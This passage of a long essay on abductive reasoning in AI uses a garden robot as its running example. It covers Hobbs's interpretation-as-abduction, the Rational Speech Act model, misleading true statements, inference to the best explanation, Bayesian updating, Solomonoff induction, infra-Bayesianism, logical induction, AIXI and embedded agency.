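The hearer can't inspect the speaker's plan, and the content of the utterance is often the best evidence of it. Knowing the speaker's intention may also not help. A hearer who doesn't understand the phrase "coin copier" learns nothing from being told that it means whatever the speaker intends, and needs to know how coins and copiers might be related. Finally, the hearer may not care about the plan. A patient tells the story of an illness, while the doctor listens for signs of particular diseases. A spy who overhears a technical detail wants to know how it fits with other intelligence, not why the technician mentioned it.

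Norvig and Wilensky's argument conflicts with the last of these reasons. A chess player who chooses the best moves can beat an opponent who doesn't, but in conversation, they argue, "the speaker is always right", so if the hearer finds an excellent interpretation that the speaker didn't mean, communication has failed. This is true when the aim is to communicate, but the spy's aim is to understand the situation, and he may succeed without ever learning what the technician meant. Hobbs's first claim is about understanding a situation, so it covers both cases, but an agent has to know whether it is trying to communicate or to understand the situation.

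Literal meaning can't replace the informational account, because the words alone don't identify the office in Boston or the person who called.

In relevance theory, hearers also go beyond the literal words, but they do so to learn as much as possible rather than to explain what they hear. Hobbs considers the two theories almost entirely compatible. They agree here because "John called" explains "somebody at the office called" and also supports more conclusions than that statement does.

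The two aims can still favour different hypotheses. "John called to announce that he is emigrating" would support even more conclusions, but the hearer has no reason to believe it. Relevance theory must therefore limit the search for conclusions, and Hobbs says only that it does so appropriately. In weighted abduction, the cost of each extra assumption limits the search.

### What the speaker could have said instead

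Hearers also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves unsaid. If someone says that John has three children, most hearers conclude that he doesn't have five, although the sentence would still be true if he did. As Hobbs describes the reasoning, the speaker probably means one thing because she would have used other words to mean the other. In his 2004 chapter, he left this kind of inference for future research.

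The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, is a mathematical version of this reasoning. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents the model as three layers. Here u is an utterance and s is a state of the world that the speaker may want to convey.

- A literal listener believes whatever the words say: P<sub>L0</sub>(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s).
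- A speaker chooses words that would inform this listener: P<sub>S1</sub>(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log P<sub>L0</sub>(s | u) − C(u))).
- A pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's choice: P<sub>L1</sub>(s | u) ∝ P(s) × P<sub>S1</sub>(u | s).

⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance u is true in state s and 0 otherwise. C(u) is the effort of saying u. The larger α is, the more consistently the speaker chooses the best utterance, much as β controls how consistently an agent acts in inverse planning.

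In the standard example, a speaker and a listener can both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of these objects in mind and may say only one word. Suppose that α is 1, no word takes any effort and the listener considers each object equally likely. For the blue circle, "circle" would lead a literal listener to the right object every time, and "blue" only half the time, so the speaker is twice as likely to say "circle". The other rows follow in the same way:

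| Object in mind | Says "blue" | Says "green" | Says "square" | Says "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If the speaker says "blue", the pragmatic listener compares the probability that the speaker would say this for the blue square, 1/2, with the probability for the blue circle, 1/3. The listener therefore gives the square a 60 percent probability and the circle 40 percent, whereas a literal listener would give each 50 percent. If α is 4, the speaker is much less likely to say "blue" for the circle, and the square's probability rises to 89 percent. Prior beliefs can outweigh this effect. If α is 1 but the listener already considers the circle three times as likely as the square, the square's probability is only 33 percent.

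The model has the same nested structure as Hobbs's formula. The pragmatic listener explains why the speaker chose a word, and that explanation contains the word's literal meaning. This listener keeps a probability for every object, while Hobbs's program keeps only the best explanation. But the listener needs a list of everything the speaker could have said. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) points out that in natural language this list can be infinite.

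A listener may also have to consider what the speaker knows. If someone says that John ate some of the pizza, the listener can normally conclude that he didn't eat it all. This inference is weaker if the speaker saw only a plate of crumbs and so couldn't have known whether John finished the pizza. Scontras and colleagues cite experiments by Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller in which people adjusted their conclusions this way.

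In the basic model, a listener can narrow the literal meaning of an utterance but never depart from it, so it would believe someone who complained of paying a million dollars for a coffee. An extended version handles exaggeration by letting the speaker address different questions, such as what the coffee cost or how she felt about the price. A million dollars is an absurd price but a good way to express annoyance, so the listener infers that she is annoyed and paid somewhat more than usual. As with "boys will be boys", the listener works out what the speaker means from what she is trying to do.

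### A speaker who exploits the inference

So far the speaker has wanted the hearer to end up with true beliefs. Now suppose the neighbour left his hose running on the robot's lawn on a night when there was also a drizzle too light to wet the grass. The robot asks why the lawn is wet, and he answers, "It rained last night." The robot expects an answer to bear on its question, so it concludes that the rain wet the lawn. The neighbour foresaw this and has misled the robot without saying anything false.

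The game with coloured shapes shows why this works. Suppose that α is 1 and the speaker has the blue circle in mind, but wants the listener to choose the blue square. The pragmatic listener gives the blue square a probability of 60 percent whether the speaker lies and says "square" or truthfully says "blue". The true word is therefore just as misleading, and it lets the speaker deny that he lied. It would not have misled a literal listener, who would have given each blue object 50 percent. To mislead with a true word, the speaker has to model a listener who is reasoning about a speaker, which takes one more layer than the basic model contains.

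The basic listener has no defence. It gives a probability of zero to any speaker saying something false, so it can't suspect a lie. Nor can it suspect that the speaker chose a true statement for its misleading effect. Scontras and colleagues describe a version that gives the speaker a second motive:

U(u; s) = w × log P<sub>L0</sub>(s | u) + (1 − w) × E[V(s′)] − C(u).

The weight w measures how much the speaker cares about informing the listener. V(s′) is how much the listener would like state s′ to be true, and E averages V over what a literal listener would believe after hearing u. Erica Yoon and colleagues used this version to model politeness, such as calling a friend's ugly haircut beautiful. The same formula could describe a self-interested speaker if V measured the benefit to the speaker instead.

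Under this formula, a speaker who cares even slightly about informing the listener would never lie if every statement were strictly true or false. A literal listener who heard a lie would give the true state a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The model needs degrees of truth, which Scontras and colleagues allow, to produce white lies from mixed motives.

The listener can now infer the state of the world and the speaker's motives together. Suppose the robot thinks that rain and the hose are equally likely to have wet the lawn, and that there is a 20 percent chance the neighbour would blame the rain whatever had happened and would otherwise tell the truth. Out of 100 such mornings, he would blame the rain on all 50 when it was responsible and on 10 of the 50 when it wasn't. If he blames the rain, the probability that he is right is 50 out of 60, or 83 percent.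 The probability that he would have said so regardless rises from 20 to 33 percent, because the statement suits him. If the robot then finds evidence that rules out rain, it can be certain that he was not being honest. Asking him again would add no evidence, as with a stuck sensor, because a neighbour who has decided to blame the rain will do so every time.

A hearer also has to separate understanding a statement from accepting it. Norvig and Wilensky do this in a series of steps. The hearer works out what the words represent and imply, then what the speaker intended it to believe, and only then accepts the part that fits its own beliefs. The robot can therefore recognise that the neighbour wants it to blame the rain without accepting that the rain is to blame.

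Hobbs's formula allows a hearer to understand a statement without believing it, because it places the content inside the speaker's goal, but his worked proof ends by proving the content itself. This is harmless when an apprentice sincerely asks about a wrench, but a hearer who had to prove a liar's statement to understand it would end up believing it. Hobbs recognises that the informational account may seem false and finds such conflicts especially interesting, but the case he works out in detail is the tautology. A later paper, *Context in abductive interpretation*, proposes that the hearer explain how an utterance creates a context in which its content is true and prominent. A hearer could follow a lie this way if it kept that context separate from its own beliefs.

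The neighbour's answer could be true but misleading, so the robot also has to consider what he would have said if the hose had wet the lawn. If he would still have mentioned the rain, the robot can't use his answer to tell whether the rain or the hose was responsible.

All this reasoning takes effort, and most conversations don't require it. Norvig and Wilensky want a model that can take every step in their chain but skips most of them in ordinary cases. Elizabeth Hinkelman describes such a program in a paper in *Working Notes of the 1990 Spring Symposium on Automated Abduction* (O'Rorke, 1990). The program first uses the wording of a sentence to recognise, for example, that "Can you pass me the salt?" is probably a request. It reasons about the speaker's plans only if the wording doesn't yield a suitable interpretation.

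People seem to save effort too. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) cites evidence that they reason about each other's reasoning selectively, and that some do so more deeply than others. A suspicious hearer therefore has to estimate how many layers of reasoning the speaker has considered. A neighbour who knows that the robot distrusts convenient statements might first admit to a few small faults to gain its trust. Adding another layer to the model would let the robot anticipate this, but a cleverer neighbour could anticipate that layer too. It may be easier for the robot to check the street, because the neighbour has less control over whether it is wet than over what he says.

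## Whether the best explanation is likely to be true

Suppose the robot checks the street and finds it wet. Rain now explains everything it has observed better than the sprinkler or the hose does, but the robot still has to decide whether to believe that it rained. The argument that it should has three premises:

1. The true explanation is among those the robot has considered.
2. The better an explanation is, the more likely it is to be true.
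3. The robot can tell which explanation is better.

If all three are true, rain is the most likely of the robot's candidates. It could still be improbable, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen shows in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) with a horse race. A spectator thinks that the winner will probably be one of six horses, and that the first of the six is the strongest. She may still expect the first horse to lose. If a cheer goes up at the finish, her best explanation is that the first horse won, but she is no surer of this than before, because the crowd would have cheered any winner. The argument therefore supports belief only when the best explanation is much more likely than its rivals.

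### Understanding and likelihood

The second premise would be empty if "better" just meant "more probable". Peter Lipton therefore distinguished the "loveliest" explanation, which would give the most understanding if it were true, from the "likeliest" one. The two can differ. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power is almost certainly true but gives hardly any understanding. A conspiracy theory can make sense of many unrelated events and still be very improbable. Lipton claimed that loveliness is nevertheless a good guide to likeliness.

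Van Fraassen objected that a better explanation has to be more informative, and that a more informative theory cannot be more likely to be true. For example, "a cold front brought rain" has more ways of being false than "it rained". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the better explanation obviously has more ways of being false only when it adds something to the other theory, as it does here. Special relativity and Lorentz's older theory of the ether, for instance, make the same predictions. Most physicists and philosophers consider relativity the better explanation, but it is hard to see how it has more ways of being false.

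The philosopher Richard Boyd defended the second premise by citing the success of science. Scientists use accepted theories to design experiments, and their methods keep producing accurate new theories. Boyd argued that the best explanation of this success is that the accepted theories are approximately true. Since scientists mostly found those theories by inferring the best explanation, he concluded that this kind of inference must be reliable. Critics object that Boyd uses the rule he is defending. The encyclopedia gives the example of a community that always infers the worst explanation and whose theories constantly fail. The worst explanation of these failures is that the community's rule is reliable, so by that rule the community should conclude that the rule is reliable.

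A less circular defence appeals to past successes. In the nineteenth century, the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and others soon found Neptune. But Leverrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and that planet does not exist. The true explanation came from general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The first premise failed in this case, because Leverrier could not have chosen the true explanation however well he judged his candidates.

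There is also evidence against the third. Studies cited in the encyclopedia found that people sometimes grossly overrate the probability of simple explanations, and that they overestimate how likely an event is once they can think of an explanation for it. A program that uses weighted abduction has a similar weakness if its designers chose the costs by intuition.

### A reward that guarantees a loss

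Bayes's rule makes no mention of explanation. An agent that wants explanatory merit to count for more can add a reward r to the usual product of prior and likelihood:

P<sub>new</sub>(H) = [P(H) × P(E | H) + r(H)] / (the sum of the same expression over all hypotheses).

In the version that van Fraassen discussed, r is a fixed bonus for the best explanation and zero for the others.

Suppose the robot is sure that either rain or the sprinkler wet the lawn, but not both, and considers them equally likely. The street is wet on two mornings in three after rain and on one in three after the sprinkler. If the robot finds the street wet, Bayes's rule raises the probability of rain to 67 percent. A bonus of 1/6 for rain, as the better explanation, raises it to 75 percent.

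Van Fraassen used an argument by the philosopher David Lewis to show that such a robot will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Before it looks at the street, a bookmaker who knows its rule offers two bets:

- The bookmaker buys a ticket from the robot for €8. The ticket pays €12 if it rained, but if the street is dry, the robot cancels it and returns the €8. The robot's probability of rain, given a wet street, is still two thirds, so it considers the price fair.
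- The robot bets 50 cents at even odds that the street is wet. It considers this fair too, because the probability of a wet street is one half.

If the street is wet, the robot wins 50 cents, but it now considers rain 75 percent likely, so it agrees to buy the ticket back for €9 and loses 50 cents overall. If the street is dry, it cancels the ticket and loses the 50 cents it bet. An agent that follows Bayes's rule would buy the ticket back only for €8, so the bookmaker could not be sure of a profit.

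Douven (2020) replies in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* that a foreseeable loss is irrational only if the agent gets nothing worth having in return. Eating in a restaurant, for example, costs more than cooking at home, but it is not irrational if the meal is worth the extra money. The robot could also look ahead and refuse the last bet.

Another argument for Bayes's rule doesn't involve betting. Peter Brown showed in 1976 that an agent about to receive evidence and then make a decision can never expect, by its present probabilities, to do better with another updating rule than with Bayes's. A robot that plans to use the bonus therefore expects to do no better than it would with Bayes's rule, and worse if the bonus could change its decision. Douven objects that arguments of this kind show only how well a rule should perform according to the probabilities the agent is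 about to give up, not how well it will actually perform.

### Letting explanation guide the priors

Lipton wanted to keep Bayes's rule and use explanatory merit to choose its inputs. The rule requires a prior for each hypothesis and a likelihood for each observation, but it does not determine these numbers. If an agent gives better explanations higher priors, their merit counts without any bonus added to the rule's result, and the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

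According to the encyclopedia, it is unclear what Lipton's advice would change for someone who already gives the best explanations the highest priors for no particular reason. On the usual Bayesian view, that person's priors are as good as any other consistent set.

The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg proposed more specifically that explanatory considerations should help set an agent's prior probabilities. Some Bayesians hold that an agent with no reason to favour any hypothesis should consider them all equally likely. The priors then depend on how the agent divides the possibilities. Rain gets a prior of one half if the robot's hypotheses are "rain" and "the neighbour", but one third if the second is split into "the neighbour's watering can" and "the neighbour's hose". In Weisberg's proposal, explanatory considerations favour some divisions over others, and the agent averages the resulting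 priors, giving more weight to the better divisions. He did not specify how to calculate the weights.

Leah Henderson's *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* argues that the two approaches largely capture the same considerations, so explanation need not determine the priors. Suppose the lawn, the street and the shed roof are all wet, and rain would wet all three with probability 0.9. If each surface instead had its own unrelated cause, and all eight patterns of wet and dry were equally likely, the probability of this pattern would be only 0.125. The likelihoods alone therefore favour rain by a factor of about seven. This seems the simplest reply, at least for the kind of coherence that matters to Hobbs, because ordinary Bayesian updating already favours a shared cause.

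### What the reward might buy

People seem to give extra probability to hypotheses that explain well. In an experiment by Douven and Jonah Schupbach, participants watched an experimenter draw ten balls from one of two urns but were not told which. One urn held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and the other held 15 black and 25 white. After each draw, participants judged how well each urn would explain the results and how likely it was to be the urn in use. Their judgements of explanatory quality helped predict the probabilities they gave, even though the correct probabilities depended only on the colours drawn.

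Douven tested whether such a habit could be useful by simulating coin tosses. The coin's probability of heads was 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and two learners started out treating all 11 values as equally likely. One used Bayes's rule, and the other gave a bonus of 0.05 to the value closest to the proportion of heads so far. For each value, Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses and recorded when each learner first gave the true value a probability above 0.9.

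The learner with the bonus usually reached that point sooner, most often around the 100th toss, while the learner using Bayes's rule mostly took much longer. For a coin that always landed heads, the bonus saved nine tosses. The bonus also made the learner slightly less accurate for most values, by a measure that penalises confidence in false hypotheses, but these differences were not statistically significant. Bayes's rule was bound to be at least as accurate on average, because each value occurred equally often, which matched the learners' priors.

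Speed alone is a poor test of a learner. A learner could wait for ten tosses and then become certain of whichever value of the coin's bias matched the proportion of heads. When it was right, it would get there by the tenth toss, faster than either of Douven's learners. But a fair coin lands heads exactly five times in ten only about 25 percent of the time, so this learner would usually become certain of a wrong value.

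Douven's second simulation therefore gave errors consequences. Two hundred simulated doctors each treated 100 patients, whose risk of death rose over time. Test results arrived one by one, and a doctor intervened once some diagnosis reached a probability of 0.9. The right treatment lowered the risk and a wrong one raised it. A quarter of the doctors used Bayes's rule, and the rest used one of three kinds of bonus, in various sizes. After each round, the program replaced the less successful half of the doctors with copies of the more successful half.

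After 100 rounds, no Bayesian doctors were left in any of the 100 runs. The simple bonus did best, with an average size of only about 0.01. Its users would save 14 more patients per 10,000 than users of one of the other two bonuses, and 24 more than users of the third.

Douven's simulation shows that a bonus can help an agent that has to act under a fixed rule, but not that Bayes's rule gives the wrong probabilities. Studies suggest that doctors start treatment once the probability of disease passes some threshold, but Douven assumed the value of 0.9. A Bayesian doctor who wanted to save lives would act at a lower probability when a patient was deteriorating quickly. The simulation did not include such a doctor, so the bonus may have helped mainly by making doctors act sooner. Dellsén and Trpin's *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence* uses simulations to compare rules for handling uncertain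 evidence, such as the reading of a noisy sensor.

### Simplicity and Solomonoff induction

Simplicity is the explanatory virtue with the most developed mathematics. In the 1960s, the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where its observations come from. If the observations so far form a string of bits x, Solomonoff induction gives this string the probability

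M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>,

where the sum covers all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one do not count separately. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same quantity as the result of feeding coin tosses to a computer as its program: M(x) is the probability that its output will begin with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

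Each extra bit halves a program's weight. For a sensor that alternates between on and off, the Apperception Engine's theory with a general rule had a length of 5, and its theory that in effect lists the readings had a length of 28. If these lengths were in bits, the shorter theory would have about eight million times the weight of the longer one.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this predictor makes only a limited total error. Suppose a computable process μ produces the bits, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for μ. Then, apart from a constant that depends on the programming language,

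Σ<sub>t</sub> E[(M(1 | x<sub>&lt;t</sub>) − μ(1 | x<sub>&lt;t</sub>))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

Here x<sub>&lt;t</sub> is everything observed before step t, and E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce. The left side adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities over an endless future. If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the total is at most about 35. An error of 0.1 contributes 0.01, so on average the predictor will be off by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times.

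The proof relies on μ being one of the hypotheses, with a weight of about 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>. Whenever μ predicts better than the mixture, μ's share of the total weight grows, so the mixture can never fall far behind μ. The same reasoning applies to any Bayesian learner. Demski and Garrabrant note that if a hypothesis has prior π, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most −log π.

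The guarantee holds for any computable world, whether or not it is simple. The predictor has to give some programs more weight than others, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to one.

The length of the shortest program for a hypothesis, however, depends on the programming language. A program in one language will run in another with a translator added, so changing languages lengthens the shortest program for any hypothesis by no more than the length of the translator. That length is fixed, so an endless stream of data will outweigh it, but the robot has seen only a limited number of mornings. If "rain" takes 10 bits and "sprinkler" 12 in one language, rain is favoured by four to one. In another language they might take 15 and 11 bits, which would favour the sprinkler by 16 to one. Solomonoff induction therefore turns a preference for simplicity into exact numbers, but those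 numbers depend on which language someone chooses to measure simplicity in.

Van Fraassen doubts that simplicity is a sign of truth even if the universe as a whole is simple, because part of a simple structure can look very complicated. "All living descendants of Geoffrey of Monmouth" is a short description, but it would be very hard to pick out the same people by their addresses and blood types. Our success with simple theories may also reflect what we are able to notice. A frog that sees only moving objects will catch plenty of insects, but its success doesn't show how many predators are sitting still nearby.

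### Whether a good predictor must also explain

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no program can determine what every other program will eventually print. As an ideal, though, it shows how far prediction can go without an explanation in Hobbs's sense. Each program in the mixture could explain the observations, but prediction doesn't require choosing one.

Sometimes an agent cannot tell from the evidence which theory is true. Three theories explained the readings of the Apperception Engine's two sensors, and they agree about every future reading, so the predictions would be perfect whichever theory was true. If their sizes of 12, 16 and 17 were lengths in bits, the smallest theory, which includes an unseen third sensor, would keep 16 times the weight of the second and 32 times that of the third, however many readings arrived.

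This may be enough for a robot that only watches, but a robot that also acts needs to know more about causes to predict the effects of its actions. After a rainy night, a wet street is good evidence of a wet lawn, but drying the street won't dry the lawn. Many predictors that have only watched the garden could be wrong about what would happen if the robot swept the street or turned off the hose. Hobbs's first claim is therefore more plausible for agents that have to act in new ways than for those that only have to predict their next observation.

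### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's best-known objection concerns the first premise. He argues that an agent can choose only among explanations that somebody has thought of, so its choice may be "the best of a bad lot". Comparing rain with the sprinkler shows the robot which explanation is better, but to believe that explanation, the robot must already believe that the truth is probably one of the two.

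One reply is that evolution has given us a talent for thinking of the right hypotheses. Van Fraassen answers that natural selection favors traits that worked in the past and does not prepare a species for new problems. When soot darkened the trees of industrial England, moth populations became darker because pale moths were easier prey, not because moths began to have more dark offspring.

Another reply is that an agent often has to choose. Van Fraassen agrees, but distinguishes acting on a hypothesis from believing it. A hiker may have to choose between jumping over a crevasse and spending a night on the mountain that would almost certainly kill her. Jumping doesn't show that she expects to reach the other side. Similarly, the robot could cancel the watering on the assumption that it rained while still doubting that it did.

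Van Fraassen also gives a broader argument. There are probably many theories nobody has formulated that would explain the evidence at least as well as our best one. They disagree with each other, so most of them are false. If all we know about our theory is that it belongs to the group of theories that explain the evidence this well, we should consider it probably false too. Van Fraassen thinks he knows what is wrong with this argument, but his diagnosis depends on a theory of knowledge in which inference to the best explanation is not a rule.

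The objection is much stronger against theories about the basic structure of the world than against explanations of wet lawns. The robot can investigate whether its list usually contains the true cause. In the first tally of 100 mornings, rain and the sprinkler accounted for 24 of the 25 wet ones. If the robot had reliable ways to check those causes, it has good evidence that its list is nearly complete. It has no such evidence for kinds of situations it has never met.

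### A learner without the true hypothesis

In learning theory, the first premise is called realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis has nonzero prior probability. When this assumption fails, a Bayesian learner has the same problem as van Fraassen's agent, because its probabilities must add up to one, so when one false hypothesis loses credence, others must gain it.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, demonstrate this with a fair coin and a learner that considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. The same numbers apply to a garden where the lawn has a 50 percent chance of being wet each morning, independent of other mornings, and the robot believes that the true rate must be 40 or 60 percent. Each wet morning multiplies the odds of 60 percent against 40 percent by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each dry morning divides them by 1.5,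 so only the difference between the numbers of wet and dry mornings matters.

| Wet mornings minus dry mornings | Probability of the 60 percent hypothesis |
|---|---|
| −12 | 0.8% |
| −5 | 11.6% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 88.4% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

After 1,000 mornings, a difference of about 30 in either direction is normal, even though the rate is exactly one half. Yang and Zhu calculate that by then there is about a 73 percent chance that the learner is more than 99 percent sure of one of the two false hypotheses. After a million observations, the chance is 99 percent. More data makes the learner more confident, but in the long run the data doesn't support either hypothesis over the other. The difference keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so a robot that watched forever would keep swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

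If one hypothesis is closer to the truth, the learner will eventually favor it, but may first become confident in a worse one. Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin and considers only two values for the probability of heads, 0.42 and 0.6. Although 0.42 is closer to the true value of 0.5, after 1,000 tosses the learner is still more than 99 percent sure of 0.6 in 14.8 percent of cases.

Yang and Zhu were trying to understand a problem in biology, where Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees often give a tree nearly 100 percent probability, even though different models of evolution can give conflicting trees this much probability from the same data. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar behaviour in macroeconomics and neuroscience. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) rejects Bayesian methods as a general way to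 find the probability that a model is true, although it allows that such probabilities can be useful for prediction.

The robot's predictions are less bad than its beliefs. Since each hypothesis had a prior of one half, the robot's total loss is at most one bit more than that of the better hypothesis. But this guarantee covers only prediction, and Hobbs's agent is looking for hidden causes. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, a learner's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of hidden quantities may be wrong, and it may fail to identify causes.

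### What to do about a missing hypothesis

Theo Kuipers proposed a more modest rule, under which the agent infers only that its best explanation is closer to the truth than the others it considered. This rule doesn't require any of those explanations to be true, but the agent can still misjudge which is closest, as when Yang and Zhu's learner favoured 0.6 although 0.42 was closer to the truth.

Lipton and Alan Musgrave suggested accepting the best explanation only if it is also good enough. They had no general test for this, but the robot can use a statistical one in the garden. If the lawn is wet on 60 percent of mornings, the robot should count about 600 wet mornings in 1,000, give or take 15. If it counts 500, it can reject both the 60 percent and the 40 percent hypotheses, even without a better one. This check is effective provided the robot tests for the right kind of misfit.

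A third proposal is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", so that the list always contains the truth. But a catch-all makes no predictions, so the robot cannot tell how well it explains anything. The robot could get predictions from it by taking "none of the above" to mean that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Suppose this version has a prior of 10 percent and the two original hypotheses share the rest. After 500 wet mornings in 1,000, the odds in its favour are about three million to one. But this version is an ordinary hypothesis, so it can also be false. If a timer wets the lawn every other morning, the robot will conclude that the rate is 50 percent and never notice the pattern, because all its hypotheses treat the mornings as independent.

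#### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to every possible observation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, a set of probability distributions. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in the set, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case across them. A hypothesis can therefore describe the lawn without restricting at all what happens in the street.

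Suppose the robot's hypothesis is that the chance of a wet lawn each morning is between 40 and 60 percent, and can vary in any way within that range. The robot loses 10 if it leaves the garden cushions out and the lawn gets wet, and it always loses 5.5 if it brings them in. In the worst case, leaving them out loses 6 on average, so the robot brings them in every night. It never has to choose between 40 and 60 percent, so it does not switch back and forth between them. But it can be too cautious. If the true chance is 50 percent, it would have lost only 5 on average by leaving the cushions out.

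This approach weakens the first premise without removing it, because some incomplete hypothesis on the list still has to be true. The agent could include one that allows everything, which can't be false, but its worst case would be so bad that the guarantee would be almost worthless. The theory is also mainly about choosing well, so it can protect an agent that doesn't know why the lawn is wet, but it doesn't provide the explanation.

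#### Agents that cannot work everything out

The robot may also have the right hypothesis and not realise it. Suppose it knows exactly how water runs off the roof, but needs a week to calculate whether last night's runoff reached the lawn. Until then, it can't tell whether its theory predicts a wet lawn, so it doesn't know how much a wet lawn supports the theory. Bayes's rule assumes that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. The sure-loss argument has the same limitation, because a bookmaker who has calculated more of the consequences could find bets that guarantee a loss for the robot, even if the robot follows Bayes's rule as well as it can.

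Updating on each new proof isn't enough to solve this. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent that starts with computable probabilities therefore has no correct hypothesis about mathematics, and its beliefs can oscillate wildly as it learns more true statements.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, requires something weaker than perfect consistency. It treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The agent has to set its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

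Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that does this and proved that its probabilities converge and become consistent in the limit. They also showed that it can learn patterns long before it can prove them. For example, it will eventually assign a probability of about 10 percent to each possible value of a distant digit of π, unless some fast method can predict the digits better. This is a reasonable way to be uncertain about a fact that is already fixed. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the proofs give no useful bound on how long the robot would have to wait for good beliefs about its roof.

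A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's paper, objects that such ideals offer real agents no guidance. Solomonoff induction weighs all computable strategies but is not itself computable, and logical induction weighs all fast strategies but is slow. Any real agent is one of the strategies that the ideal weighs. The commenter argues that calling such an agent an approximation of the ideal is like saying that a good chess player approximates the rule of consulting every possible player and weighting their moves by past results.

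Another commenter replies that searching every line of play in chess is impossible too, yet programs play well by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the rest. An impossible ideal can therefore suggest a practical method. For explanation, this would require a similar shortcut that lets an agent search a small part of the possible hypotheses and still notice when the true one is outside that part.

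## The agent as part of the world it explains

When the robot leaves the hose running overnight and finds the lawn wet in the morning, the correct explanation is its own action. Many theories of rational agents give the robot no good way to reach this explanation, because they describe an agent that looks at the world from outside, as Alexei looks at his video game.

### AIXI's standpoint outside the world

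AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines Solomonoff induction with planning. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Demski and Garrabrant use it to show what an outside standpoint involves. At step k, with m steps in all, AIXI chooses the action that achieves

max Σ … max Σ [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] × Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>.

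Here r<sub>k</sub> is the reward at step k. The last sum covers every program q that would turn AIXI's actions into a given series of observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each max stands for a choice of action at one step, and the Σ after it sums over the observations and rewards that AIXI might receive in return.

The actions are inputs to the program q, so q doesn't have to explain where they come from. No such program could, because AIXI chooses the actions and is uncomputable, while every environment it considers is computable. AIXI therefore never appears in its own hypotheses. It is also larger than any environment it considers, since it weighs all of them at once.

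Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent has problems that AIXI does not have in any form. This objection is separate from the fact that nobody can run AIXI. A robot could imitate AIXI's calculations with a short list of programs, but AIXI has no method the robot could copy for finding itself in the garden.

### The robot explains its own mistake

Suppose the robot's log of the previous evening is missing. The robot then has to treat its own act as a hidden cause, like rain, which requires it to know something about itself. AIXI is never in this position because it always has a complete record of its actions.

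Suppose it rains one night in five, and rain wets the lawn nine times in ten. A running hose always wets the lawn, and nothing else can wet it. If the robot forgets to turn off the hose one evening in 20, independently of the rain, a wet lawn raises the probability that it left the hose running from 5 percent to about 23 percent. If the robot also knows that its battery ran low last night, and that it forgets the hose half the time when that happens, the probability rises to about 85 percent. The battery affects the lawn only through the robot's behaviour, so the robot can use this evidence only if its world model includes itself.

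Hobbs's claim that actions are usually steps in a plan doesn't help here, because the robot had planned to turn the hose off and the low battery stopped it. His qualification about unplanned actions covers the case, but the robot needs an account of its mechanics as well as its goals.

### Finding itself in its own world model

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the general problem, which researchers call naturalized induction, in a technical report. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes the problem as using sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent.

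A description of the physical world includes water, soil, wires and voltages, but nothing labelled "my moisture reading". Demski and Garrabrant discuss a proposal that divides the agent's knowledge into three parts: what it knows by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. For the robot, the bridging hypothesis might be that its moisture reading is the voltage in a particular wire of the machine beside the shed. If someone has swapped that wire with the one from the thermometer, the robot can have a perfect model of the garden and still misinterpret every moisture reading.

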